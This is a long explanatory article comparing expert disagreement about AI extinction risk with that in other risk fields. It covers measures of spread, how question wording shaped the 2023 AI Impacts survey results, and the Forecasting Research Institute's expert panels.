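# Is expert disagreement about AI outcomes wider than in other risk fields?

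## What expert disagreement is and how to measure it

Expert disagreement is the distance between experts' answers to the same question. It matters most for decisions that must be made before the evidence is complete, such as how high to build a sea wall, what earthquake a nuclear plant must withstand, or how much to spend on preventing the next pandemic. It has also become a large part of the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI), because prominent researchers give very different probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Some people also claim that experts on other dangers disagree much less.

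### The claim and the replies to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, write that "Other technological dangers had more consensus about them" in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. They think roughly 100 out of 100 of its scientists would have said that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. They contrast this with the three researchers who received a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligent machines, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares take the split as a sign of an immature field. This doesn't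 reassure them because, in their view, physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a bomb, whereas AI companies build stronger systems every year without understanding how they work inside.

The comparison is loose. The figure of 100 out of 100 is a guess about what the scientists would have said, and three laureates make a very small panel. The nuclear question is also easier. Read naturally, it assumes the war happens and asks only how bad it would be, though people could argue more about whether it will happen. The AI question covers both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts guided, says that opinion on the likelihood of "loss of control" (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way back) "varies greatly". It attributes the variation to disagreements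 about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

The usual evidence for the size of the split is a list of well-known people's estimates of the probability of "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% for the safety researcher Paul Christiano and 20% for Bengio. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) puts LeCun at effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that such numbers are hard to compare, since many of the people quoted give no time frame and "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of human power. It lists Hinton at 10–20%, while Yudkowsky and Soares put his "independent personal assessment" above 50%. The word "independent" suggests that the higher number leaves out his colleagues' opinions, but the list gives only the lower one.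 People also get onto these lists partly because their views are striking.

A different reply is that AI risk has no experts in the sense that other dangers do. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Timelines* that no field of experts studies when AI will transform the world, and that no job or credential makes anyone an authority on it. He wrote that relying on AI researchers alone would be like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, because they have part of the picture but forecasting is a separate activity. He was writing about timing rather than danger, but his point applies to both, because the probability of an AI catastrophe this century depends heavily on when powerful systems arrive. If he is right, comparing AI researchers with climate scientists means comparing a loosely defined group with a profession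 that studies the question being asked.

Climate science also has an institution for reaching agreement, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has existed since 1988. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts this with AI, where he found no real mechanism for forming a scientific consensus. The panel's authors meet repeatedly and work towards reasoned agreement without voting. Where they fail to agree, they use standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. Some of the agreement that outsiders see in climate science therefore comes from decades of meetings, so a fair comparison with AI has to use the views climate scientists give when asked separately. Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Andrew Ng have said that AI researchers need a consensus like the climate scientists', as Analytics India Magazine reported. When the two appeared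 with a third pioneer, Fei-Fei Li, at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, The Current found no consensus among them on the technology's biggest challenges.

### Asking experts for numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts separately to state their judgments as numbers, usually probabilities. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many such studies, explains in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* why words are too imprecise. Members of a committee that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency once had to attach numbers to the terms in the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' "likely" included probabilities that others called "not likely". Two experts can therefore disagree greatly while using the same word, or agree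 while using different ones.

An elicitation produces subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something given all their evidence. They are personal, but they must follow the laws of probability, so someone who gives a flood a 10% chance must give a 90% chance to no flood. When there is plenty of data on identical repeated events, a person's probability should also approach the observed frequency.

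Morgan illustrates the interview with a colleague who has often driven to the airport. The interviewer first asks for the longest time the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he recalls a 60-minute drive when he missed his flight. After a little more questioning, he raises the maximum to 65. The interviewer then asks for the shortest time and the probability of arriving within particular times, and builds a curve from the answers. The interviewer asks for the best estimate last, because people who name a central value early tend to stay too close to it. Even so, most people give ranges that are too narrow. Morgan cites 21 studies with over 10,000 questions in which the truth should have fallen outside people's stated ranges 2% of the time but did so much more often.

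Morgan argues that elicitation only makes sense where some people have predictive expertise, and he doubts that anyone does when human and social behaviour decides the outcome. This matters for AI because a catastrophe would depend on companies, governments and users as well as on machines. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* raises a related objection to climate forecasts, citing work in decision theory which shows that subjective probabilities need not capture what an expert knows. A scientist may believe only that a chance lies between 1% and 20%. If a survey makes this person pick one number, the choice is partly arbitrary, and some of the measured disagreement is noise.

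### Being unsure and disagreeing

Individual uncertainty is the width of the range one expert gives for a quantity. It is easy to confuse with disagreement, but either can change without the other. Suppose the engineers on two five-person panels each estimate how many more years an old dam will last.

On the hesitant panel, all five engineers give a best estimate of 60 years and say the true figure could be anything from 20 to 180. On the divided panel, the best estimates are 20, 35, 60, 100 and 180 years, and each engineer is sure his own is right to within 10%. The hesitant panel is very uncertain but does not disagree, while the divided panel disagrees widely even though each engineer is confident. Neither panel gives the town a clear date for replacing the dam. The hesitant engineers may all be right, but at least four of the divided engineers must be wrong, because their ranges do not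 overlap.

If a survey collects only best estimates, a panel whose experts agree but are each unsure will look as if it knows the answer. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, therefore recommend asking each expert for a full probability distribution, and advise against using the scatter between single answers to measure uncertainty. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* reports that group sessions on risks to New Zealand bays brought experts' answers closer together but left the experts less sure of them.

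For a one-off event, an expert's probability already expresses how uncertain they are, and 50% means complete uncertainty about whether it will happen. Five experts who all say 50% don't disagree at all, though none of them has any idea of the outcome. If two say 1% and three say 99%, they disagree widely even though each is nearly certain. Hanea and colleagues point out that a range around the probability has no clear meaning for an event that will happen once or never. They would still ask experts for one, since it may make them think harder, but would use only the best estimate. The spread between experts is therefore nearly all there is to measure for an AI catastrophe.

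### Three measures of spread

Suppose five experts give the following probabilities for some disaster: 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%.

The interquartile range holds the middle half of the answers, from the 25th percentile to the 75th. With five answers in order, these are the second and the fourth, so the range runs from 1% to 10%. It shows where most of the panel stands, and one extreme answer cannot move it far. But its width in percentage points is a poor measure of disagreement about rare events. If the middle half of a panel's answers runs from 0.01% to 0.1%, the width is less than a tenth of a point and the panel looks almost unanimous, yet its members differ by a factor of ten, as they do in the first panel.

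The quartile ratio, which is the 75th percentile answer divided by the 25th, reflects this. Here it is 10 divided by 1, or 10. A ratio of 1 means that the middle half of the experts gave the same answer.

The third measure, the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms, uses every answer. Taking logarithms turns each factor of ten into one step: written in per cent, the five answers become −1, 0, 0.70, 1 and 1.70. Their average is 0.48. The standard deviation is then the typical distance from that average:

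s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

where xᵢ is each logarithm, x̄ their average and n the number of experts. For this panel s is 1.03, so a typical expert sits about one order of magnitude from the centre. Where a study publishes only its quartiles, one can estimate s by dividing the logarithm of the quartile ratio by 1.35, which is exact if the logarithms follow a bell curve. Here that gives 0.74, which is too low because the 0.1% and the 50% lie further out than a bell curve would put them.

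Even a few answers of exactly zero make it harder to measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. If the most sceptical expert says 0% instead of 0.1%, an analyst must either drop the answer or replace it with a small number, because zero has no logarithm.

| Measure | Answers 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 50% | Answers 0, 1, 5, 10, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range | 1% to 10% | 1% to 10% |
| Quartile ratio | 10 | 10 |
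| Standard deviation of logarithms | 1.03 | 0.70 if the zero is dropped; 2.3 if it becomes one in a million; 3.6 if it becomes one in a billion |
| Highest answer divided by lowest | 500 | no finite value |

Dropping the zero makes the panel look more united because it removes the most extreme answer. Replacing the zero with another number makes the result depend on which number the analyst picks. The quartile ratio avoids this problem as long as fewer than a quarter of the answers are zero. If two of these five answers were zero, the 25th percentile would be zero and the quartile ratio would also be undefined.

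The quartile ratio also has weaknesses. In small panels, it depends on how the software interpolates between answers. Another standard convention puts the quartiles of the same five answers at 0.55% and 30%, a ratio of 55. The ratio also shrinks as probabilities approach 100%. Estimates of 90% and 99% have a ratio of only 1.1, even though one expert sees a 10% chance of avoiding the outcome and the other a 1% chance. This difference is clearer in the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds here are 9 and 99, a ratio of 11. None of these measures shows whether a panel forms one broad cluster or two opposing camps, so it is necessary to look at the individual answers as well.

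### Why the full range misleads

Newspapers and advocates mostly quote the lowest and highest answers. The gap between these tends to grow as more people are asked, even if the disagreement among them stays the same, because each additional person might give a more extreme answer. If answers follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 3.4 standard deviations with 14 experts and about 6.5 with 1,000.

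The gap between the highest and lowest answers tends to grow with the number of experts surveyed, and it grows enormously when answers vary by orders of magnitude. Suppose a profession's answers centre on one in ten thousand, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. In a survey of 14 members, the highest answer will typically be about 2,500 times the lowest. In a survey of 1,000, it will be about three million times the lowest, and journalists will report that the experts are hopelessly split, even though the spread of opinion in the profession is the same in both cases.

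The range of a set of estimates tends to widen as the sample grows, so comparing full ranges would make AI look more divided than other fields even if it were not. AI surveys can reach thousands of people, while an elicitation on a physical hazard may have a dozen. Hanea and colleagues report that the usual advice is to recruit between four and ten. Medical statisticians deal with a related problem, because they often have to recover a standard deviation from a published range. Hozo, Djulbegovic and Hozo (2005), in *Estimating the mean and variance from the median, range, and the size*, worked out simple formulas for doing so. *Time Trends of Acrylamide Exposure in Europe* applied them as a rule of thumb, dividing the range by four for samples of 16 to 70 and by six for larger ones. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size,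 median*, found the 2005 method too crude and built the sample size into the estimate itself.

Measured disagreement also depends on how the experts were chosen. Morgan picks experts to cover every major school of thought rather than to form a representative sample, so a small panel can look more divided than its profession. A voluntary survey can overstate or understate disagreement, depending on who responds.

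### Four kinds of question

Even a good measure of spread misleads if it compares answers to different kinds of question. Studies of risk use four kinds, and a single survey can mix several. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for instance, covers the money lost to cybercrime, the year a major government will restrict an AI release, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

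**A physical quantity**, such as the amount the Earth will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles, has a true value that measurement can approach. Physics rules out most values, so experts' best estimates seldom lie many factors of ten apart. But a small disagreement about a quantity can produce a vast one about a probability. Suppose two hydrologists estimate the highest flood of the coming century. One expects 4 metres and the other 5, both with a standard deviation of half a metre. On a bell curve, the first would put the chance of the flood topping a 6-metre levee at 0.003% and the second at 2.3%. The same disagreement is a 25% difference in expected height and about a 700-fold difference in probability.

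Experts in climate elicitations often estimate quantities, while the best-known AI question is about the probability of an extreme outcome. Because of this arithmetic, comparing the two directly would make AI experts look far more divided than climate experts, even if underlying views of the world differed just as much within each field.

**A date** has to be converted to a wait, counted from the year of the survey, before the quartiles can be compared as a ratio. If the quartiles of a 2026 survey are 2040 and 2060, the waits are 14 and 34 years, and the ratio is 2.4. Dividing the calendar years gives 1.01, which is meaningless. Some people will answer "never", and if more than a quarter do, the upper quartile has no value.

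**A yearly frequency** is how often a kind of event happens per year, such as an earthquake above a given strength at a given site. Experts can usually start from a base rate, the record of how often such events have happened, although the record is thin for the rarest ones. Converting yearly frequencies into probabilities over a longer period changes the spread between experts' estimates. If one expert expects an event once in 1,000 years and another expects it once in 100 years, their estimates differ by a factor of ten. If each year is independent of the others, their probabilities of at least one event in a century are 9.5% and 63%, which differ by a factor of less than seven. Estimates of once in 100 years and once in ten years also differ by a factor of ten, but the probabilities for a century are 63% and almost 100%, which differ by a factor of only about 1.6.

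**The probability of a single unprecedented catastrophe** cannot be estimated from a record of past cases. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* tells assessors to estimate an event's probability from the frequency of similar outcomes where reliable data exist, and to use expert judgment where they do not. Human extinction is the extreme case. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* of existential hazards points out that it has never happened, and that the risk tends to arise where social, environmental and economic systems interact in ways that are hard to model. Nobody can score the estimates afterwards either, because if humanity reaches 2100, people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 30% will both have considered survival likely.

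### What the claim has to show

Expert disagreement is wider about AI only if the middle half of AI experts' answers covers a wider range than the middle half of answers from experts on another danger to the same kind of question. An AI extinction probability should be compared with an extinction probability for nuclear war or a pandemic, and the year in which experts expect some AI capability should be compared with another date. The main measure of spread is the quartile ratio, with the standard deviation of the answers' logarithms as a check where individual answers are public. The best evidence would come from the same people answering identically worded questions about several dangers, since that removes differences in who took part and how the organisers asked.

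If experts on nuclear war or engineered pandemics disagree just as widely when asked the same kind of question, then the kind of question explains the disagreement about AI. Experts in any field would then disagree this much when asked for the probability of something that has never happened. Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right that AI is an immature field, but they would need evidence other than the width of the disagreement.

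## The 2023 survey of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will match people and how good or bad the consequences will be. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest wave. The October 2023 wave was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and is useful for studying disagreement because the organisers randomly gave people different versions of the same question. If the groups' answers differ, the wording caused the difference. A survey with only one version of each question can't measure this framing effect.

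### Who answered, and which questions they saw

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five AI conferences or in one journal, and had working email addresses for 18,459 of them. They described the topic in the invitation as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. In a pilot, far more people replied when offered $50, so the organisers offered it to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders, and 15% took part.

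To keep the survey to about 16 minutes, the organisers gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. Everyone got a question on the long-run impact of advanced AI. Near the end, each person also got one of three questions about extinction, with half seeing the first version and a quarter seeing each of the others. The question about when machines would be able to do every task received usable answers from 1,714 people, and the question about when machines would be able to do every job received them from 774.

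### How likely the researchers think extinction is

In the most widely assigned version of the question, 1,321 people were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues added in the journal version of the paper, published under the same title in October 2025, that 47% gave at least 10%.

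The preprint gives the width of the interquartile range, 19 percentage points, but not its two ends. Since the median is 5%, the 25th percentile must lie between 0% and 5%, and the 75th between 19% and 24%. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the quartiles are most likely 1% and 20%. If so, roughly a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less, another quarter put it at 20% or more, and the quartile ratio is about 20. The ratio can't be below 4.8, which would require quartiles of 5% and 24%.

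Some of this gap may come from researchers reading the question differently. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says it isn't clear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction and how much to a permanent loss of human power. Two researchers who expect the same future could give different answers because only one would call it disempowerment.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

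The survey used two wordings to ask when AI would reach a milestone. Half the respondents saw probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and said how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half saw periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and said how likely AI was to reach the milestone within each. A person with a settled view should give the same forecast either way.

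The two groups gave very different forecasts. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasts from people who named years gave it a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who named probabilities. In the 2016 and 2022 waves, people who named years also tended to give earlier forecasts. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they give the two equal weight.

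The same thing happens with narrower milestones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers and used retail sales as an example. Of the respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do a salesperson's job, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. But respondents asked for the probability of this happening by 2043 gave a median answer of only 50%. Their answers also varied considerably, with the middle half ranging from 30% to 90%.

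### Every task or every occupation

A larger gap appears when the question changes from tasks to occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. It is much larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier.

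This may not be purely a framing effect. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Just before answering the occupation question, people had also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through particular jobs could have changed people's expectations, or that some people considered when employers would actually adopt the machines, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility.

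Research articles seldom mention the gap. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint and found that seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the task forecast, and one gave both.

### How wording compares with disagreement

Adamczewski's reanalysis also gives the 15th, 50th and 85th percentile answers for each version, so readers can compare the effect of wording with the disagreement among people who saw the same version.

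| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of automating all tasks | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of automating all occupations | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of automating all tasks within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of automating all occupations within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

Among respondents asked to name years, changing "tasks" to "occupations" multiplied the median wait by 3.5. Among people who read the task question, the 85th percentile wait was about seven times the 15th. If the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve, the 75th percentile wait was about 3.6 times the 25th, so the change of wording moved the median by about the same factor as separates those two percentiles. Asking for probabilities at fixed years, instead of years at fixed probabilities, had a smaller effect, a factor of two.

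The same difference looks much larger in the lower half of the table, where the median chance of automation within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations, a factor of 15. As with the hydrologists and their levee, a moderate disagreement about a quantity produces a large disagreement about a probability.

Adamczewski recommends pooling the task and occupation answers into one headline result. In the pooled answers, the middle half of experts gave between a 1% and a 60% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automatable by 2048. That quartile ratio of 60 overstates how far the experts disagree with each other, because some of them were asked a question that reliably produces later dates. He accepts that a purist might call expert opinion unstable or undefined instead of divided.

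Still, researchers given the same version of a question disagreed. Adamczewski found opinion "extremely polarised" on whether all occupations would be automated by 2080 or 2100, with one large cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%. The answers about tasks never split so sharply. The researchers may not realise how far apart they are. Of the 671 who were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

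### Three questions about extinction

Wording had less effect on the extinction answers. The second version asked 661 people how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so this should be no more likely than extinction from AI in general. But the median rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 19.4%. The difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey found a similar difference. Perhaps describing how the disaster would happen makes it easier to imagine.

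The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% between the first and second versions of the question, but Grace and colleagues report that the share of people who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. Because so many answers were exactly 5% or 10%, the median jumped from one to the other when that share passed half.

The third version, given to 655 people, limited the question to extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years. The median stayed at 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Either the researchers expect most of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit. Because different people saw each version, we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

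The median answers to the three versions of the extinction question differ by at most a factor of two, but among people who read the first version, the upper quartile is about 20 times the lower. Most of the spread in these answers must therefore come from differences between respondents, not from these changes in wording. In the date questions, wording can produce a difference as large as the one between experts.

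### Five outcomes that must add up to 100%

Every respondent also had to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, and 38% of respondents gave that outcome at least 10%. On the face of it, these numbers should be higher than the answers about extinction alone, because respondents had to assume that the machines would exist, and "extremely bad" could cover disasters short of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

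The format probably explains much of the difference. Someone who wants to put 60% on disaster has only 40% left for the four other boxes, and may hesitate to leave so little. Someone who thinks disaster is practically impossible still has to enter a number for it, and may put a few per cent. Both tendencies would make researchers look more alike than they are. High answers were less common in this format. One person in ten gave the worst outcome 25% or more, while about a quarter gave 20% or more when asked directly about extinction. Most respondents (64%) put some probability on both the best and the worst outcome.

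The two formats also give different pictures of how opinion changed between 2022 and 2023. The mean probability for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. The mean answer to the first extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%, although only 149 people answered that question in 2022.

### Round numbers

Critics have asked whether people who write 5% mean a much smaller probability. Few people have practice with tiny probabilities, and a percentage box may prompt them to think in whole numbers. In another study, college graduates who had seen example odds of rare events gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude lower.

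AI Impacts replies that a person whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. It's hard to see why they would pick 5%. Many others gave 10% or 50%, which can't plausibly all be clumsy ways of writing one in a million. The median answer was also higher among people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines (9%) than among those who had thought about them little (5%). If thinking more about the subject led people to use tiny numbers, one would expect the reverse.

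AI Impacts grants that many answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a per cent, but points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. This is a good defence of the median, but not of the measures of spread. The quartile ratio could change enormously, because the lower quartile is probably 1%. If the researchers at that quartile meant one in 100,000, the ratio would be 20,000 instead of 20.

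The third extinction question shows how sensitive the ratio is to the lower quartile. Its interquartile range is 19.9 points wide, which suggests quartiles of 0.1% and 20%, and so a ratio of about 200. The median and upper quartile are about the same as in the first version, but the ratio is ten times larger because the lower quartile is 0.1% instead of 1%. Adding a deadline may have led more people to choose very small numbers, but it is unlikely to have made researchers ten times as divided.

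### The people who didn't answer

The 15% response rate could bias the results, since people who worry about AI might be more willing to fill in a survey about its future. The organisers argue that 15% is ordinary for such a large mailing. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. That analysis predicted a lower rate, about 10%, for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

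"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia were also less likely to reply. Most of these differences seem to matter little for the extinction answers. The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia. It was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia, so more replies from that group would, if anything, raise the overall figure.

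AI Impacts makes two further arguments. First, hardly anyone left after seeing the questions about risk, since 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. Second, respondents who had talked about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most also gave a median of 5%, and worry about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey.

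Both arguments are persuasive about the median, but an effect on disagreement is harder to rule out, because researchers who find the whole subject silly may not take part. In 2024 the organisers asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Two of the 12 who did so wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention shifting from present risks to long-term ones. Suppose that people who would answer 1% or less make up a quarter of the respondents but were only half as likely to take part as everyone else. They would then be 40% of the profession. The profession's 25th percentile would be the answer now at about the survey's 16th percentile, which could be far below 1%. The median would change little, but the quartile ratio could become several times larger.

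### Asking different experts

The choice of experts can change the result more than any of these wording changes. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the researchers' figure, and their mean was 34%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so some of the difference may come from risks other than AI. But the summit was for people who work on such dangers, and few people choose that work if they think the danger is negligible. The organisers warned that the sample probably leans towards people who take these risks seriously.

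It is less clear whether the safety leaders are more or less divided than the AI researchers, because the answer depends on the measure. The middle half of the safety leaders' answers ran from 14% to 50%, a width of 36 percentage points, nearly twice the researchers' 19. But their upper quartile was only 3.6 times their lower quartile, compared with about 20 times for the researchers. The researchers also look more divided when measured by odds, with the upper quartile's odds about 25 times the lower quartile's, compared with about six times for the safety leaders. No safety leader gave an answer below 5%. The group agrees that the danger is serious but disagrees about whether it is more likely than not, while many of the researchers disagree about whether it deserves attention at all.

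The safety leaders also agreed more about dates than the 2023 researchers did. They estimated the year by which there was an even chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. That is five to ten years after the survey, so the quartile ratio is 2. The comparison is rough because their milestone was easier than automating every task and they answered more than two years later.

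People attending a talk about the danger gave even higher estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people at Soares's Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. They adapted the first extinction question from the 2023 survey and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band in an hour. The assumption about the companies may have raised the estimates, and so may self-selection, since the audience had chosen to attend.

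Results can differ even between samples drawn in much the same way. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had published at two of the conferences used in the AI Impacts surveys. It included a similar five-way question about long-run outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Because so many answers fall on a few round numbers, the gap between 2% and 5% may again reflect a modest shift in opinion, but the ratio is larger than that between any two of the three extinction wordings.

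Lists of famous people's estimates of "doom" mix these populations. A list of three safety researchers and three people who build AI products will show a wide split even if the members of each group largely agree with one another. Whoever compiles the list decides how many of each to include.

### The spread in numbers

The table below gives the spread for people who answered the same version of a question. For the 2023 extinction questions, the quartiles are the most likely round numbers that fit the published widths. For the 2023 dates, the quartile ratios are estimated from the 15th and 85th percentiles. In every row, the last column is calculated from the quartile ratio, assuming the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve.

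| Question and respondents | Median | Middle half | Quartile ratio | Standard deviation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI; 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | about 1% to 20% | about 20 | about 1.0 |
| The same, through loss of control; 661 AI researchers, 2023 | 10% | about 1% to 30% | about 30 | about 1.1 |
| The same as the first, within 100 years; 655 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | about 0.1% to 20% | about 200 | about 1.7 |
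| Wait for a 50% chance of automating all tasks; AI researchers, 2023 | 20 years | not published | about 3.6 | about 0.4 |
| Wait for a 50% chance of automating all occupations; AI researchers, 2023 | 70 years | not published | about 4.5 | about 0.5 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100; 59 safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 14% to 50% | 3.6 | about 0.4 |
| Wait for a 50% chance of automating over 90% of roles; 59 safety leaders, 2026 | 7 years | 5 to 10 years | 2 | about 0.2 |

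## Two AI expert panels of 2025 and 2026

Respondents to the 2023 survey spent about 16 minutes on it and get no extra pay for accurate predictions. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has questioned the same experts every month since June 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asks them to explain their answers and ties part of their pay to accuracy. A second project, a Delphi study in late 2025, showed 272 experts each other's answers and let them revise their own.

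### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts of the kind policymakers tend to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. About 60 superforecasters, whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, and about a thousand members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The panel had completed nine waves by June 2026.

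Murphy and colleagues found that the differences between the four professions were small and rarely statistically significant. Most of the disagreement must therefore be among people who do the same kind of work, and mixing professions doesn't seem to have caused it.

### When one expert's range looks like disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.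 Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The dates 2039 and 2065 measure individual experts' uncertainty, not the spread of answers across the panel. On questions like this, the institute asks each panellist for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile, then reports the median of each. A typical expert's 25th and 75th percentiles are therefore 26 years apart. The three medians could be the same whether every expert gave exactly these dates or a quarter of them expected AGI by 2030 and another quarter not before 2080.

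The dates also leave out the 20% chance that no such agreement comes before 2100. Someone who held exactly the median views would see a 50% chance of AGI by the late 2050s.

Murphy and colleagues have a way of separating uncertainty from disagreement. They fit a curve to each expert's three numbers and average the curves into one pooled forecast. The variance of a pooled forecast has two parts:

variance of the pool = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

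The first part is individual uncertainty and the second is disagreement. Individual uncertainty would account for almost all the variance among the hesitant engineers with the old dam, and disagreement for almost all of it among the divided engineers. In the first three waves, disagreement made up 51% of the variance and individual uncertainty 49% across the questions that let experts express uncertainty.

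The two are also about equal on particular questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives both for AI's share of US electricity use and for the share of US sales of new drugs that will come from drugs AI helped discover.

| Question | Middle half of experts' best estimates | Ratio | A typical expert's own middle half | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2030 | 5% to 10% | 2 | 4.5% to 12% | 2.7 |
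| Electricity, 2040 | 8% to 20% | 2.5 | 6% to 20% | 3.3 |
| Drug sales, 2030 | 2.2% to 10% | 4.5 | 2% to 10% | 5 |
| Drug sales, 2040 | 10% to 50% | 5 | 10% to 43% | 4.3 |

The AGI quartiles are 13 and 39 years from 2026, a ratio of 3. If the AGI question follows the same pattern as the other questions, the ratio between the experts' own median waits is also roughly 3. This guess is close to the 3.6 estimated for the 2023 researchers on the automation of all tasks.

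### A forecast that events have tested

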